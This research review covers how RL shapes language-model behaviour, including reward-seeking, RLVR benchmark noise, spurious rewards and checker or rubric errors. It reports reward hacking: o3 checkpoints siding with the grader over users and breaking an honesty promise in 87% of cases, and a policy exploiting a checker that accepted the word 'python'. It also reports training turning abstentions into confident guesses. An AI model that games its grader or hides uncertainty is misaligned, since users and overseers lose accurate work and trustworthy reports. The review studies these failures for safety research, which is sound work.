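Researchers now treat sycophancy as a failure that public benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and kept those that improved safety scores without losing much general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, including on a held-out benchmark and in longer audit conversations, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers.

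The project tested training methods and did not involve decisions about releasing a product. In its 2025 post, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before deployment, but did not name a test or a score that would stop a launch. It is therefore unclear how much these measurements now influence releases.

### Does a model follow its users or its grader?

A model can pass a sycophancy test because it has learned to do what the user intends, or because it has learned to produce whatever the grader seems to reward. Both kinds of model give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish them. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

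The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed these beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set of documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. A second set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies used double quotation marks:

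gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds when the users do

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other one. The documents had to give the two conflicting preferences because, in early experiments, models that learned one authority's preference often attributed it to others. The researchers also did not state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might detect the test and choose the answer that looked best.

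They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When neither side was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

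In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
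|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The researchers also checked the method on models whose training goals they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

The evidence covers only coding tasks and one RL run, and the o3 versions were not the released product. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored the grader. Because the run focused on capabilities, the result is only indirect evidence about training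 on human preferences.

The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not replicate the result with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RL on checkable answers. This doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run makes a model more reward-seeking.

### Predicting which traits spread

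Several groups have borrowed mathematics from population genetics to predict which behaviors RL makes more common. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the change depends on how common a behavior is before RL and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. If a fraction π of the model's answers show the behavior, and they score g standard deviations above the rest, its growth per batch is roughly proportional to

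π × (1 − π) × g

So for the same g, a behavior found in half of all answers grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. A rare behavior can look harmless for much of a training run and then spread quickly.

A trait can also spread because it occurs in answers that earn reward for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features of a model's internal activity during RL on school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size and path of the change varied, and the example used only three features. Agreement with users could spread in a similar way if answers that people like for their clarity or warmth also tend to agree with the user.

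Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on a single task for 1,000 batches, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward in all of them. If developers divide the batches evenly among ten tasks, each such trick can earn reward in only 100, while working out what the grader rewards can still earn it in all 1,000.

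An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough. This is awkward for developers because adding varied tasks is a standard way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

This result is not inevitable, since developers can also reward better traits. OpenAI has used RL on realistic conversations to train honesty and openness to correction, and reports evidence that the approach can work. Whether reward-seeking takes over in a real model also depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Both are hard to measure from ordinary training answers, because an answer written to satisfy a grader can be identical to one written to help the user.

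## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o update rewarded answers that users liked, whether or not they were right. For mathematics and programming, a developer can instead use a program to check the final answer against a key or run the code against tests, and reward only what passes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method as a last training stage after preference tuning and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the method famous in *DeepSeek-R1* by training a base model with RL alone, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a required format.

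The method is cheap because it needs no annotators. DeepSeek also had a technical reason to avoid a neural reward model, which it found "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Preference rewards kept a smaller role. DeepSeek added them in a later stage for helpfulness and safety, according to an updated version of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

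Most of the replications listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) use the same algorithm, GRPO. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

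The average reward is the share of training problems the model solves, and its score on a mathematics benchmark is the share of test problems it solves. The learning curve and the benchmark score therefore measure almost the same quantity, which was never true with a reward model. Researchers again had something close to a game score, but they also inherited the known weaknesses of both fields' measurements.

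### Thirty questions

The 2024 AIME mathematics contest, a popular test, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves half of such questions on average, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The model could easily score 40% on one set of 30 questions and 60% on another.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change when the model and the questions stay the same. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Prompt format also affected scores, and instruction-tuned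 models did worse without their usual chat template.

They then retested published models using the same procedure, averaging ten runs on each AIME test and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table lists two starting models, each followed by models trained from it.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
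| Open-RS1 (RL) | 85.1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B (RL) | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gains. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the older test. Two 30-question tests are weak evidence of overfitting, though other RL-trained models showed the same pattern.

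The researchers recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Repeated runs average out randomness in how a model answers, but not the effect of which 30 questions the test contains. They also don't measure variation from training, since every run used the same trained copy of each model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed ended up to 7.7 points apart in accuracy, a wider spread than any change of data or recipe in the study produced.

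### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model that many RLVR researchers used, and measured how much its MATH-500 score rose from 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
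| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A researcher who tested a new reward only on this Qwen model could have reported a gain of over 20 points from a signal that carried no information. The wrong and random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Even with Qwen, correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

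Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often worked through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That increase is only about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

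Part of the rest may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results, and found that most had significantly under-reported their models' scores before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 64.3% before training, almost 15 points above the score in *Spurious Rewards*. Relative to that higher score, the random reward added about 6 points and the correct one about 14. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different settings, but it suggests that much of the training taught the model to answer in the expected format.

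Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence that held-out test items, NLP's main protection against memorization, had leaked into the Qwen model's pretraining text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems.

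Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, and the team concluded that contamination explains the effect. That conclusion is a little too strong, because long chains of arithmetic are a different task from competition mathematics, and because the team also replaced the 1-or-0 reward with a graded one that gave partial credit for close answers.

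The mechanism is still in dispute. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's limit on each update, which it shares with PPO. Suppose a single update may raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A word at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but the limit for a word at 0.85 would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit has no effect. Noise can therefore make words that are already likely even more likely. Choshen and colleagues suspected a related effect in translation in 2019, when a constant reward raised BLEU.

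In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt this explanation because the limit affected at most 0.2% of words in their Qwen runs and scores often rose when they removed it. They found that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They take this as evidence against contamination, but acknowledge that both the base Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having seen MATH-500. They propose that random rewards mislead a strong model less because most of its answers are right. This better explains why such a model avoids harm than why it improves, since random rewards favor neither right nor wrong answers on average.

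Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence that leaked test items don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from just before the start of a later pretraining stage with more task-focused data, and the other from just after. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the earlier version gained 2.9.

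When the earlier version had written them, one run of the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Reporting only the best run would have greatly overstated the typical gain. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, but none did without it. Since the random text contained no problem to solve, training must have strengthened a way of answering that the model already had.

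### What a checker removes and what it leaves

Using a program to check answers removes several causes of trouble in earlier cases. No hurried labelers take shortcuts, and length, headings and flattery earn no reward unless they help the model reach the right answer. However, the program can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for example by treating "0.5" as different from "1/2", while software tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, an attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

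How much an error matters depends on whether the policy can exploit it. If errors are random, the useful signal is

average reward for right answers − average reward for wrong ones = 1 − share of right answers rejected − share of wrong answers accepted

If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the average reward for right answers is 0.7 higher than for wrong ones, instead of 1 higher, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. A policy can also over-optimize a faulty checker, as it can a faulty reward model. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", so the policy learned to write the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6%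 to 0.6%.

An accurate checker can also encourage a model to guess. With a reward of 1 or 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers, which raises the benchmark score and makes the model less reliable. A high score in mathematics is therefore no evidence that a model is honest. Most requests to an assistant also have no answer key.

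### Rubrics bring judgment back

For advice, explanations and other open-ended requests, developers began to write a list of criteria for each prompt and have a model judge check them one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / sum of all weights

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause, and 2 for not recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that recommends urgent care and no dangerous dose, but omits the cause, scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A blank answer scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend a dangerous dose.

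Unlike a single preference vote, a rubric states the grading standard, but the result still depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric stayed the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge graded medical answers during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge, but better grading can't fix a rubric that lists the wrong things, and judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of prompts.

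A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) had more encouraging results. After training, the number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average answer became a third shorter. The training score peaked in the third of five passes and then declined. A check with a second judge was inconclusive, so the gain may be partly specific to the first judge.

Some developers combine the two kinds of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a nine-to-one mixture of rubric scores and program checks, with the checks included to limit reward hacking. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports testing its rubric against held-out expert judgments before using it for training. Translation researchers had long tested metrics this way.

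### Standards in 2026

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard that draws on both fields. Researchers would publish the checker's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, plot a trusted reward beside the training reward, and report variation between seeds. They would also test more than one model family, include a random reward as a baseline, and use benchmarks newer than the model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends spurious rewards as a control. Research still needs much more variety in model families, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

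Some researchers have adopted RL's remedy of repeating training with different random seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with an older one over three seeds and finds gains of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports three paired seeds. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses three to six seeds per setting but only 90 validation problems, and acknowledges that its intervals exclude the random variation from which problems were chosen. At 50% accuracy, that variation alone produces a standard error of about 5 points.

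Other studies still train only once. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for some measurements of speed, but not for a 2-point gain from RL, because the difference between seeds can be larger than that. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) notes that RLVR studies rarely report error bars because of the compute required. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the same reason for using one seed per configuration, and adds that its evaluation protocol is "similar to prior influential works", a reason that would remain even if compute were plentiful.
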